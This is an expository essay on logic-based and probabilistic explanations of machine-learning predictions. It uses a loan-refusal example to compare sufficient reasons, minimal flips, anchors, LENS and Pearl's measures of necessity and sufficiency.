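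A single pass is enough because fixing more facts can never destroy a guarantee. If the low income can't be dropped while two other facts are fixed, it also can't be dropped when only one of them is fixed. *Unifying Formal Explanations* points out that this holds only for exact sufficiency. When the prediction only has to hold with a certain probability, fixing an extra fact can lower that probability, which makes the search harder.

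The check is the difficult step, because 30 free yes/no features give more than a billion combinations to run through the model. The program therefore uses a solver, software that either finds values satisfying a list of constraints or proves that none exist. The constraints are the facts still fixed, a description of the model, and the requirement that the prediction be different. Any solution is a counterexample, an input that has all the fixed facts but gets another prediction. If there is no solution, the fixed facts guarantee the prediction.

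A decision tree reaches its output through a series of questions about the features. It is easy to describe to a solver because each path through the tree becomes an if-then statement. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives an example in which an age of at least 30 and an income below 50,000 lead to the output 1. For a neural network, Ignatiev and his co-authors use linear constraints and on/off variables, because each unit in the networks they consider either passes on its weighted sum or outputs zero.

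Shih and his co-authors instead translate the whole model once into a decision diagram, a kind of flow chart that gives the same answer as the model on every input. Finding reasons in the finished diagram can be quick, but the diagram may be enormous. Even for naive Bayes, a simple kind of classifier, their upper bound on its size grows roughly as 2 to the power n/2, where n is the number of yes/no features. That is about a million nodes for 40 features and about a quadrillion for 100, although they say real diagrams can be much smaller.

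Either way, the program needs access to the model's internals. Cooper and Amgoud, in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers Under Constraints*, observe that the only way to test exact sufficiency on a black box, where one can only submit cases and read the results, is to search the entire space of inputs.

The guarantee also depends on which inputs count as possible. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026), which computes sufficient reasons for neural networks, lets every free feature take any value between its lowest and its highest. *FAME* (2026) considers only inputs in a small neighbourhood of the case. A set that guarantees the prediction over the full range also guarantees it in the neighbourhood, but not always the reverse. The lender's sentence is true only with the full-range guarantee, since the next applicant with a past default may be very different from this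 one.

### When a prediction has several reasons

A lender that sends only one of two sufficient reasons has made a choice, even if nobody noticed and the order of columns in a spreadsheet determined it. Darwiche and Hirth reserve the word "because" for decisions with exactly one sufficient reason. In their example, a college's model admits Greg, who passed the entrance exam, has applied before and has work experience. The exam together with either of the other two facts is enough, so they won't say that he got in because of either combination. By this standard, the lender could write "because you have a past default" to an applicant with a good income, but not to our applicant, whose decision has two sufficient reasons.

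They do allow statements that combine "even if" with "because". The lender could write that the model would have refused the applicant even without the past default, because of low income and low savings. That statement is correct because, without the default, low income and low savings would together be the only sufficient reason. A letter that cites the default and then adds this sentence would tell the applicant about both grounds.

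Darwiche and Hirth also define the complete reason for a decision, which joins all its sufficient reasons with "or". For our applicant it is "a past default, or low income and low savings". The number of sufficient reasons may grow exponentially with the number of features, but *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) notes that the complete reason can still be compact. Darwiche and Hirth call a fact necessary if it appears in every sufficient reason, and changing a necessary fact on its own always changes the decision. Watson and his co-authors measure a different kind of necessity. Our applicant has no necessary facts in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, because the two sufficient reasons have no facts in common.

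Reasons that the lender leaves out can matter to people other than the applicant. Another of Darwiche and Hirth's models admits anyone who passed the exam and meets at least one of four other conditions, which are having a high grade average, having work experience, having applied before and coming from a rich town. Susan passed the exam, has high grades and comes from a rich town. Her home town made no difference to her admission, since her grades would have been enough. Yet {exam, rich town} is also a sufficient reason for it, which proves that the model discriminates by home town. If the exam were enough by itself, the rich town could be removed from that reason, so the model must reject somebody who passed. That person can't come from a rich town, and would get in if they did. An auditor who saw only {exam, high grades} couldn't tell that the model treats home towns differently.

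Several sufficient reasons can be equally short, so length won't always determine which one to give. Bounia, Goliot and Chafik, in *Impact of Weight Functions on Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees*, describe a bank's model with four features, in which one refusal has three sufficient reasons of three facts each. The banker would rather not cite the client's age, because the client can't change it, so the banker weights each feature, with age lowest, and a solver finds the reason with the greatest total weight. This is a sensible way to help the client, but a lender could also use weights to keep an embarrassing reason out of its letters while still making every letter correct.

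### Minimal changes that flip the prediction

We can also look for sets of features whose values could be changed to alter the prediction. Such a set is a minimal flip if changing only some of its features could not alter the prediction. Our applicant has two minimal flips, {past default, low income} and {past default, low savings}. The counterfactual explanation that the lender could have sent used the first.

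Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, prove that sufficient reasons and minimal flips determine each other. Every minimal flip includes at least one fact from every sufficient reason. If a change left some reason untouched, that reason would still guarantee the original prediction. Here, a minimal flip therefore removes the past default and raises either income or savings.

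Conversely, every sufficient reason includes at least one fact from every minimal flip. If a set included no fact from some flip, that flip could change the prediction while leaving the set intact, so the set would not guarantee the prediction. The default belongs to both flips, so it is sufficient alone. A reason without it needs the low income to block the first flip and the low savings to block the second. In general, the sufficient reasons are exactly the minimal sets that include a fact from every minimal flip, and the minimal flips are exactly the minimal sets that include a fact from every sufficient reason. This theorem follows from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty devices, where the problem is to find components whose failure would explain every symptom.

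An example in the same paper shows how easily people overlook a sufficient reason. A decision tree predicts whether a user will read or skip an item from the item's author and length, whether it starts a new thread, and where the user is reading. The tree predicts "reads" for a short item by a known author in a new thread. Ignatiev and his co-authors conclude by inspection that {short, new thread} is the only sufficient reason. But the rules they print also predict "reads" for every short item by a known author, whether or not the thread is new, so {short, known author} is also a sufficient reason.

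Making the item long changes the prediction, and so does changing the thread and the author together. A sufficient reason must therefore include the length and either the thread or the author.

Programs can use this relationship to list all the reasons for a prediction, so no one has to find them by inspection. It also shows why knowing one reason may not be enough for people who want a different outcome. They have to change at least one fact in every reason, and the letter may mention only one reason.

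### Finding the smallest reason

No fact can be removed from the deletion procedure's answer, but a smaller reason may exist. The first run above ended with two facts when one would have been enough. The literature on neural networks has separate terms for these two kinds of minimality. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) uses "subset-minimal" for a set with no removable member and "cardinally minimal" for a set of the smallest possible size.

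In 2018, Ignatiev and his co-authors gave a second procedure, which finds the smallest set by learning from failed guesses. It could run as follows on the lending example.

1. The program guesses that no facts are needed. The solver finds an applicant whom the model approves, with no default and a good income but otherwise like ours. Any sufficient set must therefore include the default or the low income.
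2. The program guesses {low income}. The solver finds an approved applicant with no default and good savings, so any sufficient set must also include the default or the low savings.
3. The default is the only single fact that meets both requirements. The program guesses {past default}, and the solver proves that no counterexample exists.

The two requirements in this run are the applicant's two minimal flips. Each guess is the smallest set that meets all the requirements found so far, so the first guess to succeed is as small as possible. But in the worst case the number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of features, whereas the deletion procedure needs only one check per feature.

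Computer scientists classify such tasks by how fast the work can grow as the model gets larger. A task takes polynomial time if the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for NP-complete or coNP-complete tasks, and most researchers believe there is none. A correct "yes" is easy to confirm for an NP-complete task, and a correct "no" for a coNP-complete one. Checking sufficiency is coNP-complete in general. One counterexample proves that a set is insufficient, but proving that it is sufficient requires ruling out every counterexample. Tasks complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ are probably harder still, because researchers expect them to stay difficult even with an instant solver for NP-complete tasks.

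*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) collects known results and adds new ones for tree ensembles, which are models made of many decision trees that vote. The table combines these results with those that Subercaseaux and colleagues, and Cooper and Amgoud, summarise for finding a single reason.

| Task | One decision tree | Tree ensemble | Neural network |
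|---|---|---|---|
| Check whether a set is sufficient | Polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a set with no removable member | Polynomial time | One coNP check per feature | One coNP check per feature |
| Decide whether a sufficient set of a given size exists | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Decide whether a flip of a given size exists | Polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |

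It is easy to check whether a set of facts guarantees a single tree's prediction. The program ignores every branch that contradicts those facts and checks whether the remaining branches all give the same prediction. Ensembles are harder to check because a counterexample has to change enough trees' votes at once, and a value that changes one tree's vote may make another's harder to change. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is hard even for one tree because, although each candidate set is easy to check, there may be a huge number of them. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) shows that a program can list all of a tree's minimal flips for a given case in polynomial time, whereas the list of sufficient reasons may be exponentially long.

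Bassan and his co-authors found that limiting the number of trees removes the difficulty for every task in the table except finding the smallest reason, while making the trees smaller does not. The work then grows roughly as the number of end points per tree raised to the power of the number of trees. With 100 end points per tree, two trees give 10,000 combinations, which is trivial, but ten trees give 10²⁰. The researchers therefore advise developers who care about explanations to use a few deep trees instead of many shallow ones.

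Their results for linear models are more surprising, because people often cite these as models that anyone can understand. A linear model adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. Finding even the smallest sufficient reason for one linear model takes polynomial time, but when just two of them vote, checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete.

All these results concern the worst case, and running times on real models may differ. A short reason is no harder to read when it takes a long time to compute, so exact sufficiency shifts much of the work from the applicant to the lender's computer. That seems preferable, as long as the computation can be completed.

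### Leaving out impossible cases

The definition so far requires a sufficient set to guarantee the prediction for every combination of feature values, including combinations that can't occur. Suppose the lender's form automatically records low savings for anyone with a low income, so no application can combine a low income with good savings. Without this rule, the solver may still use such an application as a counterexample, which forces low savings into the reason. If we add the rule to the solver's constraints, that counterexample disappears and {low income} becomes sufficient for a refusal. Cooper and Amgoud prove that every ordinary sufficient reason contains a reason that is sufficient under the constraints, so adding true constraints never makes a longer reason necessary.

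*Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* shows how to convert the problem with constraints into the ordinary one, which existing tools can solve. But the shorter reason guarantees the prediction only for inputs that satisfy the constraint. If a clerk overrides the form and enters good savings for someone with a low income, the model may approve an applicant who, according to the letter, would always be refused.

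Constraints can also produce misleading reasons. Suppose the form has a fifth feature, bankruptcy, which the model ignores, and everyone with a bankruptcy on record also has a past default. The model then refuses every bankrupt applicant, so {bankruptcy} meets the definition of a sufficient reason under the constraints. Nothing can be removed from this reason, even though the model never uses bankruptcy. Cooper and Amgoud call such reasons superfluous.

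A prediction can also have very many sufficient reasons. In one example, the model returns the value of one feature, and a constraint sets that feature to "yes" whenever at least half of the others are "yes". With twenty other features, there are 184,756 ways to choose ten of them, and each choice is a sufficient reason, in addition to the obvious one, which is the value of the returned feature itself.

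Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to discard any reason whose coverage, the set of possible cases to which it applies, lies wholly within the larger coverage of another. {Past default} applies to every bankrupt applicant and to others besides, so they discard {bankruptcy}. In the example with twenty features, only the feature that the model uses remains. The method doesn't always identify what the model uses, because when two reasons apply to exactly the same cases, it keeps one as a representative. It is also computationally hard, since testing whether a reason survives the comparison is at the same level of difficulty as finding the smallest reason for a neural network.

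Treating a dataset of recorded cases as the only possible ones takes less computation. A reason can then be found in polynomial time, even for a black-box model. However, reasons for opposite predictions can then conflict. Cooper and Amgoud imagine a model that classifies animals as mammals or not. From a dataset with no platypus, one might conclude that a mouse is a mammal because it feeds its young milk, and that an eagle isn't one because it lays eggs. The platypus does both, so the two reasons contradict each other. Exact reasons can't conflict this way, because any possible case covered by both would have to get two different predictions.

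### Guaranteeing the model's confidence as well

Many models report a degree of confidence along with the prediction, but an ordinary sufficient reason guarantees only the prediction. Chagas and his co-authors give the example of a model that sorts irises into two classes. Two measurements of the petals are enough to guarantee the class "setosa", but the model gives one flower covered by this reason a 2% chance of belonging to the other class and another a 49% chance. Someone who read only the reason might think the model was equally confident in both predictions.

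Their solution is to measure a reason by its worst case. They work with gradient-boosted trees, where each tree contributes a number to a total. The sign of the total decides the class, and its distance from zero reflects the confidence. The program uses a solver to find the total that least supports the predicted class among all inputs that share the fixed facts, instead of only checking whether a counterexample exists. The user sets a minimum, and the deletion procedure runs as before, except that a fact stays out only if this worst total still meets the minimum. A minimum of zero gives the ordinary sufficient reason. No reason can guarantee more confidence than the model has in the case itself, because the case is one of the inputs the reason covers.

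In a census dataset with fourteen features, the model was 98% confident about one person's class, but an ordinary reason with five facts guaranteed only 51% confidence. When Chagas and colleagues required the worst total to be at least half of the person's own, the program found a reason with six facts that guaranteed 89%. This reason omitted the person's age and occupation and included three other facts. In four datasets, they found a reason of the same length with a stronger guarantee for between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class.

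This would be useful to a lender that sends its less certain refusals to staff for review. A loan officer could infer from an ordinary reason such as {past default} that the model will refuse the next applicant with a default, but not whether that refusal will need review. If the reason also guaranteed a confidence above the lender's cut-off, the officer would know that it won't. The refusal could still be wrong, however confident the model is.

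## Sufficiency with high probability, at the lowest cost to the user

An exact sufficient reason can be too long to use. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a loan model where guaranteeing an approval takes six facts, including the applicant's citizenship, income, debt-to-income ratio and length of employment. If the lender cites only the income and the debt ratio, the model gives a different decision to just 2% of the people who share both. Koriche and his co-authors cite psychological research in which people could hold about seven items in short-term memory but reason about only four or five that interact. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) gives the same motive for accepting a weaker guarantee.

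Exact reasons grow long because even one rare exception means another fact must be added. *Unifying Formal Explanations* notes that this rigidity is often criticized. Tolerating a few exceptions can shorten reasons, and it also makes black-box models easier to explain, because anyone who can submit cases to a model can estimate how often the prediction stays the same when the facts in the reason hold.

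A percentage needs a population. The reference distribution, D, supplies one by assigning a probability to each alternative case. A set S of facts is then sufficient with probability δ for the prediction f(x) if

> Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that zᵢ = xᵢ for every feature i in S ) ≥ δ, where z is a case drawn from D.

The probability on the left is the precision of S. Setting δ to 1 recovers exact sufficiency, provided that D assigns every possible input a nonzero probability.

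Suppose that each of the four features in the lending model is present in half of all cases, independently of the others. Low income alone then has a precision of 3/4, because the model refuses low-income applicants unless they have both good savings and no past default, as a quarter of them do. A lender that requires a precision of only 70% could therefore give low income as the whole explanation.

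Adding a fact can lower the precision, though it can never break an exact guarantee. For example, the model refuses 5/8 of all cases but only 1/2 of those with a good income. If it refuses an applicant with a past default and a good income, citing only the good income makes the refusal less predictable than citing nothing. As *Locally-Minimal Probabilistic Explanations* (2023) points out, the procedure that drops one fact at a time can therefore keep facts it doesn't need. Suppose a model passes a form if the answers to two questions match, and a tenth of people answer "yes" to each question, independently. For someone who answered "yes" twice, dropping either answer leaves a precision of 10%, so the procedure keeps both if it requires 80%. Dropping both would have left 82%, because most people answer "no" twice.

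*Unifying Formal Explanations* reports that, even for a single decision tree, finding a set from which no group of facts can be dropped is NP-hard in the probabilistic version, although the exact version takes polynomial time. Practical methods therefore find a good rule that may not be the best.

### Anchors: reliable first, then broad

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule that is true of the case and has a precision of at least τ, which they set at 0.95 in their examples. When several rules qualify, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, the probability that a case drawn from D satisfies the rule. In the lending example, past default has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/2. Low income with low savings is equally precise but has a coverage of only 1/4. Past default is the better anchor because it applies to twice as many people. Low income alone also has a coverage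 of 1/2, but its precision is below τ.

The threshold τ has to exceed the share of all cases that get the same prediction. The model predicts refusal for 5/8 of applicants, so with τ at 0.6, the lender could explain a refusal without citing any facts. This empty rule would meet the definition and have a coverage of 1.

To estimate a rule's precision, the program makes altered copies of the case that keep the facts in the rule. For text, it replaces the other words with similar words that are the same part of speech. For a table of records, it fills in the remaining columns from another record. For images, it keeps the chosen patches and lays a different picture over the rest. In the paper, this produced images of beagles underwater and beagles with human bodies.

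The simplest version of the search builds one rule from the bottom up.

1. Start with the empty rule, which applies to every case.
2. Make a list of candidates, each of which adds one more fact about the case to the rule.
3. For each candidate, draw altered copies that satisfy it, run the model on them, and count how often the prediction stays the same.
4. Keep the candidate with the highest estimated precision. Stop if it meets the threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

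In the first round, the four candidates for our applicant have true precisions of 1 for the past default, 3/4 for the low income, 3/4 for the low savings and 5/8 for the long employment. The search stops there with the default. For an applicant with low income and low savings but no default, the search would need two rounds, since neither fact alone reaches 0.95.

Step 3 could waste many runs of the model on poor candidates. Ribeiro and his co-authors avoid this by treating the choice as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler tries to find the slot machine that wins most often in as few pulls as possible. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull tests the model on one altered copy and wins if the prediction stays the same. The program keeps a range of plausible values for each candidate's precision. At each round, it picks the leader, which has the best average so far, and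 the rival whose range has the highest top. It then draws one more copy for each and updates both ranges. It stops when the top of the rival's range is above the bottom of the leader's by no more than a small tolerance. With the paper's settings, the chosen rule's true precision has at least a 95% chance of being within 0.1 of the best candidate's.

The program then checks the winner against the threshold, drawing further copies until the whole range lies above or below it. An anchor therefore involves two kinds of uncertainty that a user who sees only the rule doesn't learn about: the model may treat up to 5% of the covered cases differently, and there is a small chance that the program has overestimated the precision.

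A search that keeps only one rule can't undo a bad choice, and it looks for a short rule without considering coverage. The full algorithm therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the ten best candidates in each round and extends all of them. Once it has found an anchor, it discards every rule with no more coverage than that anchor, because adding conditions can never increase coverage. At the end, it returns the anchor with the greatest coverage. *MAnchors* (2025) describes this search as moving gradually from a general explanation to a specific one, and proposes reusing rules from earlier searches to shorten the wait.

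This calculation does not include the user's effort. Ribeiro and his co-authors remark that short anchors tend to have higher coverage and take less effort to understand. Coverage is thus an imperfect proxy for brevity, since a rule with two common facts can cover more cases than a rule with one rare fact. Koriche and colleagues object that nothing limits an anchor's length. The program can keep adding facts until the rule reaches the precision threshold, which it eventually will, because a rule with every fact about the case has a precision of 1.

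Even that last resort depends on the description being complete. Suppose the rule can mention only which words a review contains, but the model's prediction also depends on their order. Two reviews with the same words may then get different labels. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) proves that if a share c of all cases matches a case's full description, and a share m of those gets the same prediction as that case, no explanation of it can have a precision above 1 − c(1 − m). With c at 10% and m at 80%, the limit is 98%. The limit holds because any explanation that fits the case also covers the matching cases that get a different prediction.

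Anchors can also contradict each other. Two rules with a precision of 95% may predict opposite outcomes for a case that satisfies both. Exact reasons never conflict in this way for a possible case. Ribeiro and his co-authors think this will be rare, and suggest alerting the user and perhaps raising the precision threshold when anchors conflict.

### Sufficiency for realistic cases

Altered copies may be unlike any input the model will ever receive. Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck (2021), in *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations*, argue that we may not care how a model classifies improbable or impossible inputs, and that a guarantee should refer to the distribution of the data. They first learn that distribution with a probabilistic circuit, a type of probability model that can quickly compute exact answers to questions such as how common low savings are among people with a past default.

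With this distribution as D, precision becomes the same-decision probability. Like an ordinary sufficient reason, it doesn't reflect how confident the model is, so Wang and his co-authors prefer the expected prediction, which is the average score over all the ways of filling in the missing features, weighted by their probability. It is also easier to compute. Finding the same-decision probability is NP-hard even when the classifier and the data model are both naive Bayes, but efficient algorithms exist for the expected prediction with several useful pairings of classifier and data model, including decision trees with probabilistic circuits.

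A high expected prediction guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. Suppose a model refuses whenever its risk score is at least 0.5, and the average score for a set of facts is 0.9. Cases that keep the decision can score at most 1, and the others score below 0.5. If a share p keeps the decision, the average is less than p + 0.5(1 − p), so p must be greater than 0.8. In general, for a threshold T and a highest possible score U,

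> same-decision probability > (expected prediction − T) / (U − T).

Wang and colleagues limit the number of facts instead of fixing the reliability. The user chooses a maximum, k, and the program looks for sets of up to k facts with the highest expected prediction. If several tie, it takes the set that is most probable in the data. This probability is coverage measured on realistic cases. Dropping a fact can never reduce it, so the tie-break also favours shorter sets. The program again uses a beam search, adding one fact at a time.

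Whether to fix the length or the reliability depends on whether a long rule or an unreliable one would be worse. A cap of two conditions limits what an applicant has to read, but the best pair may be unreliable. A loan officer who needs to avoid frequent mistakes could set a threshold of 95%, though the resulting rule may have nine conditions. Wang and his co-authors note that their search can also work with a fixed threshold, but that a good one is not always easy to choose.

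Their objection to artificial copies has some practical importance, because in their test on handwritten digits, anchors meant to reach 95% precision averaged only 66% on cases drawn from the learned distribution. But their own guarantee depends on how well the circuit models the data. A lender with few records of bankrupt applicants, for example, will have a poor estimate of what other bankrupt applicants are like.

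### LENS: the user chooses the comparison and the ranking

Watson and colleagues leave the reference distribution and the preferred type of rule open, so that the user can choose both. Their method, LENS, has four inputs:

- a model with two possible outcomes, which LENS can treat as a black box;
- a context, which is their name for the reference distribution;
- a finite set of candidate factors, each of which either holds or fails to hold in a given case;
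- an order of preference among those factors.

The context determines which records the explanation compares. Anne, the refused applicant in the running example, could compare herself with one similar person who succeeded, with everyone who succeeded, or only with successful applicants of about her age and income. LENS can then put Anne's values into the successful applicants' records to show which of them are enough to produce a refusal, or put the successful applicants' values into her record to show which changes would be enough for an approval.

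Factors can go beyond the model's inputs. Anne could include her sex even if the bank doesn't record it, in order to check for bias, or an intervention such as raising her income above $50,000. For a factor c and an outcome y, LENS uses two measures:

> probability of sufficiency: PS(c, y) = P( f(z) = y, given that c holds in z )
>
> probability of necessity: PN(c, y) = P( c holds in z, given that f(z) = y )

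When c is an anchor and y is the original prediction, PS is the anchor's precision. PN is the probability of the factor given the outcome. The lending example has eight equally likely combinations of default, income and savings, and the model refuses five of them. Four of the five include a past default, so its necessity for refusal is 4/5. Two of the five include both low income and low savings, so the necessity of that pair is 2/5. The fractions add up to more than 1 because one combination includes all three facts.

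LENS goes through the factors from the most preferred to the least. It accepts a factor if its probability of sufficiency is at least τ, unless it has already accepted one that the user prefers. When it has only a sample of cases, it accepts a factor only if a statistical test supports the claim that the true probability is at least τ. It returns every factor that meets the threshold, except those for which the user prefers another factor that also meets it.

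LENS also reports the cumulative necessity of the list, which is the share of cases with that outcome in which at least one listed factor holds. For a list of past default and the income and savings pair, the share is 1, so the reader learns that the model never refuses when neither holds. An anchor comes with no such figure, so its reader might take one reason for the only one.

The factors LENS returns can depend on the user's order of preference. If the user always prefers fewer conditions, LENS returns only the past default, which has fewer conditions than the pair. If the user prefers one factor to another only when its conditions are a subset of the other's, LENS returns both, since neither is a subset of the other. Watson and colleagues require a complete order, one that ranks any two factors, but several of their experiments use the subset order, which is not complete. The subset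 order suits our applicant better because LENS then returns both grounds for refusal.

The order also reflects the user's costs. If Anne ranks higher savings above a college degree, LENS will leave the degree off her list, although either would secure the loan. The order can account for reading effort too, by ranking short factors above long ones, but using a single ranking then requires deciding how many extra words an easier change is worth.

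LENS finds the lowest-cost sufficient factor only according to the ranking it is given. In the experiments that involved costs, Watson and colleagues computed them from distances between feature values and did not ask anyone how hard the changes would be. The context also affects the costs. If a better-paid job would also raise the applicant's savings, a context that varies each feature separately will leave out that benefit. Watson and colleagues also tried a context in which changes spread through a causal model of the data, and LENS then tended to select features near the start of the causal chain.

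They assume that sufficiency should take priority, and their mathematics gives this assumption some support. SHAP values a group of features by the average output when those features stay fixed and the others vary. For a yes/no model, this average is a probability of sufficiency, so a feature's SHAP weight is the average amount it adds to that probability when it joins a group. An anchor's precision is also a probability of sufficiency, and a counterfactual explanation identifies the lowest-cost change that is sufficient for the other outcome. People who use any of these methods are therefore already getting information about sufficiency. That is a good reason to build a common framework around it, but it doesn't show that people want sufficient conditions when they ask why a model made a prediction.

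The user can consult necessity when setting τ. A higher τ excludes more factors, so the list tends to account for fewer of the cases with that outcome. A user who needs to know nearly every way to be refused may have to accept less reliable rules.

Testing every candidate set takes a lot of computation, because twenty features can form more than a million sets. Watson and his co-authors say that LENS can't handle images without substantial preparation. For emails, they treated the sender, the subject line, the opening sentence and so on as single features, which reduced thousands of words to ten items.

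### Two meanings of "necessary"

Watson and his co-authors chose their definition of necessity over a better-known one and defend it with an invented sample of 100 loan applicants.

| | Degree | No degree | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Refused | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

We could measure how necessary a degree is for approval in two ways. The first is the share of approved applicants who have a degree, which is 5 out of 15, or 1/3. The second is the share of applicants without a degree who were refused, which is 40 out of 50, or 4/5. The statements "everyone approved has a degree" and "everyone without a degree is refused" are logically equivalent, but the corresponding probabilities can differ, as they do here. Watson and his co-authors call the first measure the converse of sufficiency and the second the inverse.

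They argue that 1/3 is the sensible answer, because most of the successful applicants had no degree. The 4/5 figure is high mainly because this lender refuses nearly everyone. It refused 90% of graduates, a slightly higher rate than for applicants without a degree. In their view, 4/5 measures how far lacking a degree is sufficient for refusal, which is worth knowing but is a different question.

They associate the inverse version with the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose definition concerns individual cases. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl, 2000) defines the probability of necessity as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without the cause, given that both did occur. Epidemiologists are interested in this probability when they ask whether an exposure caused a patient's disease. Courts are too. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) gives the example of tort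 law, where a defendant owes damages if the harm would probably not have happened but for what the defendant did. The share of past victims who had been exposed to the same hazard would not be enough to decide such a case.

Pearl's definition doesn't give 4/5 for the table either. Suppose a lottery had decided who got a degree, so that graduates and non-graduates were otherwise alike. Five of the 50 graduates were approved, and about ten of the 50 would have been approved without a degree. If all five are among those ten, the degree was necessary for none of them, and if none are, it was necessary for all five. The formulas in Tian and Pearl therefore allow any value from 0 to 1. To get 4/5, we would have to assume that a person's success with a degree tells us nothing about their chances without one. Watson and colleagues reply that explanations don't need such unobservable quantities, and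 that their own measure works just as well with data from a lottery.

We can often observe these quantities for a machine-learning model by changing one input and running the model again. Of the equally likely applicants who have a past default, the lending model would approve three-quarters if we removed the default and changed nothing else. Pearl's necessity for a past default is therefore 3/4, compared with 4/5 for the version in LENS. For our applicant alone, Pearl's necessity is 0, since low income and low savings would still lead to refusal. An auditor who wants to know what share of the lender's refusals involve past defaults needs the 4/5, while an applicant thinking of contesting the record of a default needs the figure for their own case.

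Pearl's measure of sufficiency also differs from precision. It is the probability that introducing the cause would produce the outcome, calculated only over cases where both are absent. Half of the approved applicants with a good income have low savings, and the model would refuse them if their income became low. Low income therefore scores 1/2 on Pearl's measure, although its precision is 3/4. The precision is higher because it also counts people whom the model would have refused anyway for a past default.

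Pearl uses this measure to explain why we blame a fire on the match and not on the oxygen. The fire needed both, so they are equally necessary. But striking a match in a room without a fire will nearly always start one, because oxygen is nearly always present, whereas adding oxygen rarely will, because someone would also have to be striking a match. People pick the match because its sufficiency is high, which depends on oxygen being common.

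Necessity in Pearl's sense can also mislead when an outcome has more than one ground. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) describes a bank that refuses a woman without evaluating her credit. Her credit still gets a necessity score of 0.18, while her gender gets only 0.045. The paper concludes that a full explanation requires sufficiency too. Pearl's approach remains in use, and *Beyond Sufficiency* (2026) adapts it to models that classify sequences of measurements over time. What it means for a fact to be "80% necessary" therefore depends on which definition of necessity produced the number.

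### Changing the reference distribution

All the figures for the lending model so far assume that features are independent and that each is present in half of all cases. The next table uses the same model and applicant but changes the reference distribution. In the middle column, past defaults occur in one case in ten. In the last column, past defaults again occur in half of all cases, but income and savings are correlated. 90% of people with a low income have low savings, compared with 10% of people with a good income. Each cell gives precision, coverage and the LENS version of necessity.

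| Condition | Independent and equally likely | Defaults rare | Income and savings linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past default | 1, 0.50, 0.80 | 1, 0.10, 0.31 | 1, 0.50, 0.69 |
| Low income | 0.75, 0.50, 0.60 | 0.55, 0.50, 0.85 | 0.95, 0.50, 0.66 |
| Low income and low savings | 1, 0.25, 0.40 | 1, 0.25, 0.77 | 1, 0.45, 0.62 |

When defaults are rare, low income with low savings has more coverage than a past default, so it becomes the preferred anchor. Our applicant would then get a different, longer explanation because the pool of other loan applicants changed. A search that kept only one rule would stop at the past default, but the beam search can keep low income for the next round and find the pair.

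When income and savings are correlated, low income alone reaches the usual precision threshold of 0.95, although the model never refuses anyone for low income alone. Whether an anchor search would accept this rule depends on how the program makes its copies. In the method Ribeiro and colleagues describe for tables, the program fixes the facts in the rule and takes the rest of the row from the data. A low income may then appear next to the savings of somebody with a good income, which breaks the correlation and returns the precision to 0.75.

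Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A loan officer who wants to know what will happen to the next person with a low income should use 0.95, because that person will probably have low savings too. Someone who wants to know which facts affect the model's output should use 0.75, because it doesn't attribute the effect of savings to income. Under a realistic distribution, even a fact that the model doesn't use can have a precision of 1. The bankruptcy in the earlier example is such a fact, and Cooper and Amgoud would call it superfluous.

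The distribution can also be more or less local. Koriche and colleagues use a family of distributions in which the probability of a case falls with the number of features on which it differs from the one to be explained:

> D(z) is proportional to exp(−σ × number of features on which z and x differ).

The user sets σ. At 0, every case is equally likely, as in the original lending example. At about 2.2, each feature has a one-in-ten chance of differing from the applicant's. Low income then has a precision of 0.99, but the empty rule has 0.98, because cases so similar to our applicant are nearly all refusals. A search with a threshold of 0.95 could therefore return the empty rule, which contains no facts. A very local distribution shows that the decision is stable, but gives the applicant no reason for it.

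A lender that quotes a precision should therefore say which applicants the figure refers to and how it varied the other facts. Exact reasons need less of this detail. Past default, for example, has a precision of 1 in every column of the table, and would have the same precision under any other distribution that includes applicants with a past default. Its coverage and necessity would still depend on which applicants were considered.

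## What a sufficient condition leaves out

A loan applicant who learns that a past default was enough for the refusal might spend months getting it off their record, apply again, and be refused for low income and low savings. The lender's first explanation was correct but didn't help the applicant, because it left out the other grounds for refusal. Most theoretical objections to sufficient conditions are likewise about what the explanation omits, not whether it is true.

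### What to do next

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives a formal account of when an explanation is a reliable guide to action. Someone who has not yet applied can use a sufficient explanation, because it states conditions under which an action guarantees a result. After a refusal, a person who wants a different result needs a counterfactual explanation. Beckers thinks sufficient explanations are of little value to that person because they ignore what would have happened otherwise.

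Advice also requires knowledge of the applicant's world, because acting on one fact can alter another. In Beckers's example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings is more than 225,000. Savings equal three-tenths of income plus an initial deposit, and people with savings above a million also rent a safety deposit box. A program trained to predict the bank's decisions could learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Having a box is then a perfect anchor, but it would be absurd to advise anyone to rent one. Watson and colleagues explain that necessity and sufficiency are converses in logic but not in causation. If high savings are necessary for having a box, then having a box is logically sufficient for high savings, but renting a box doesn't increase anyone's savings.

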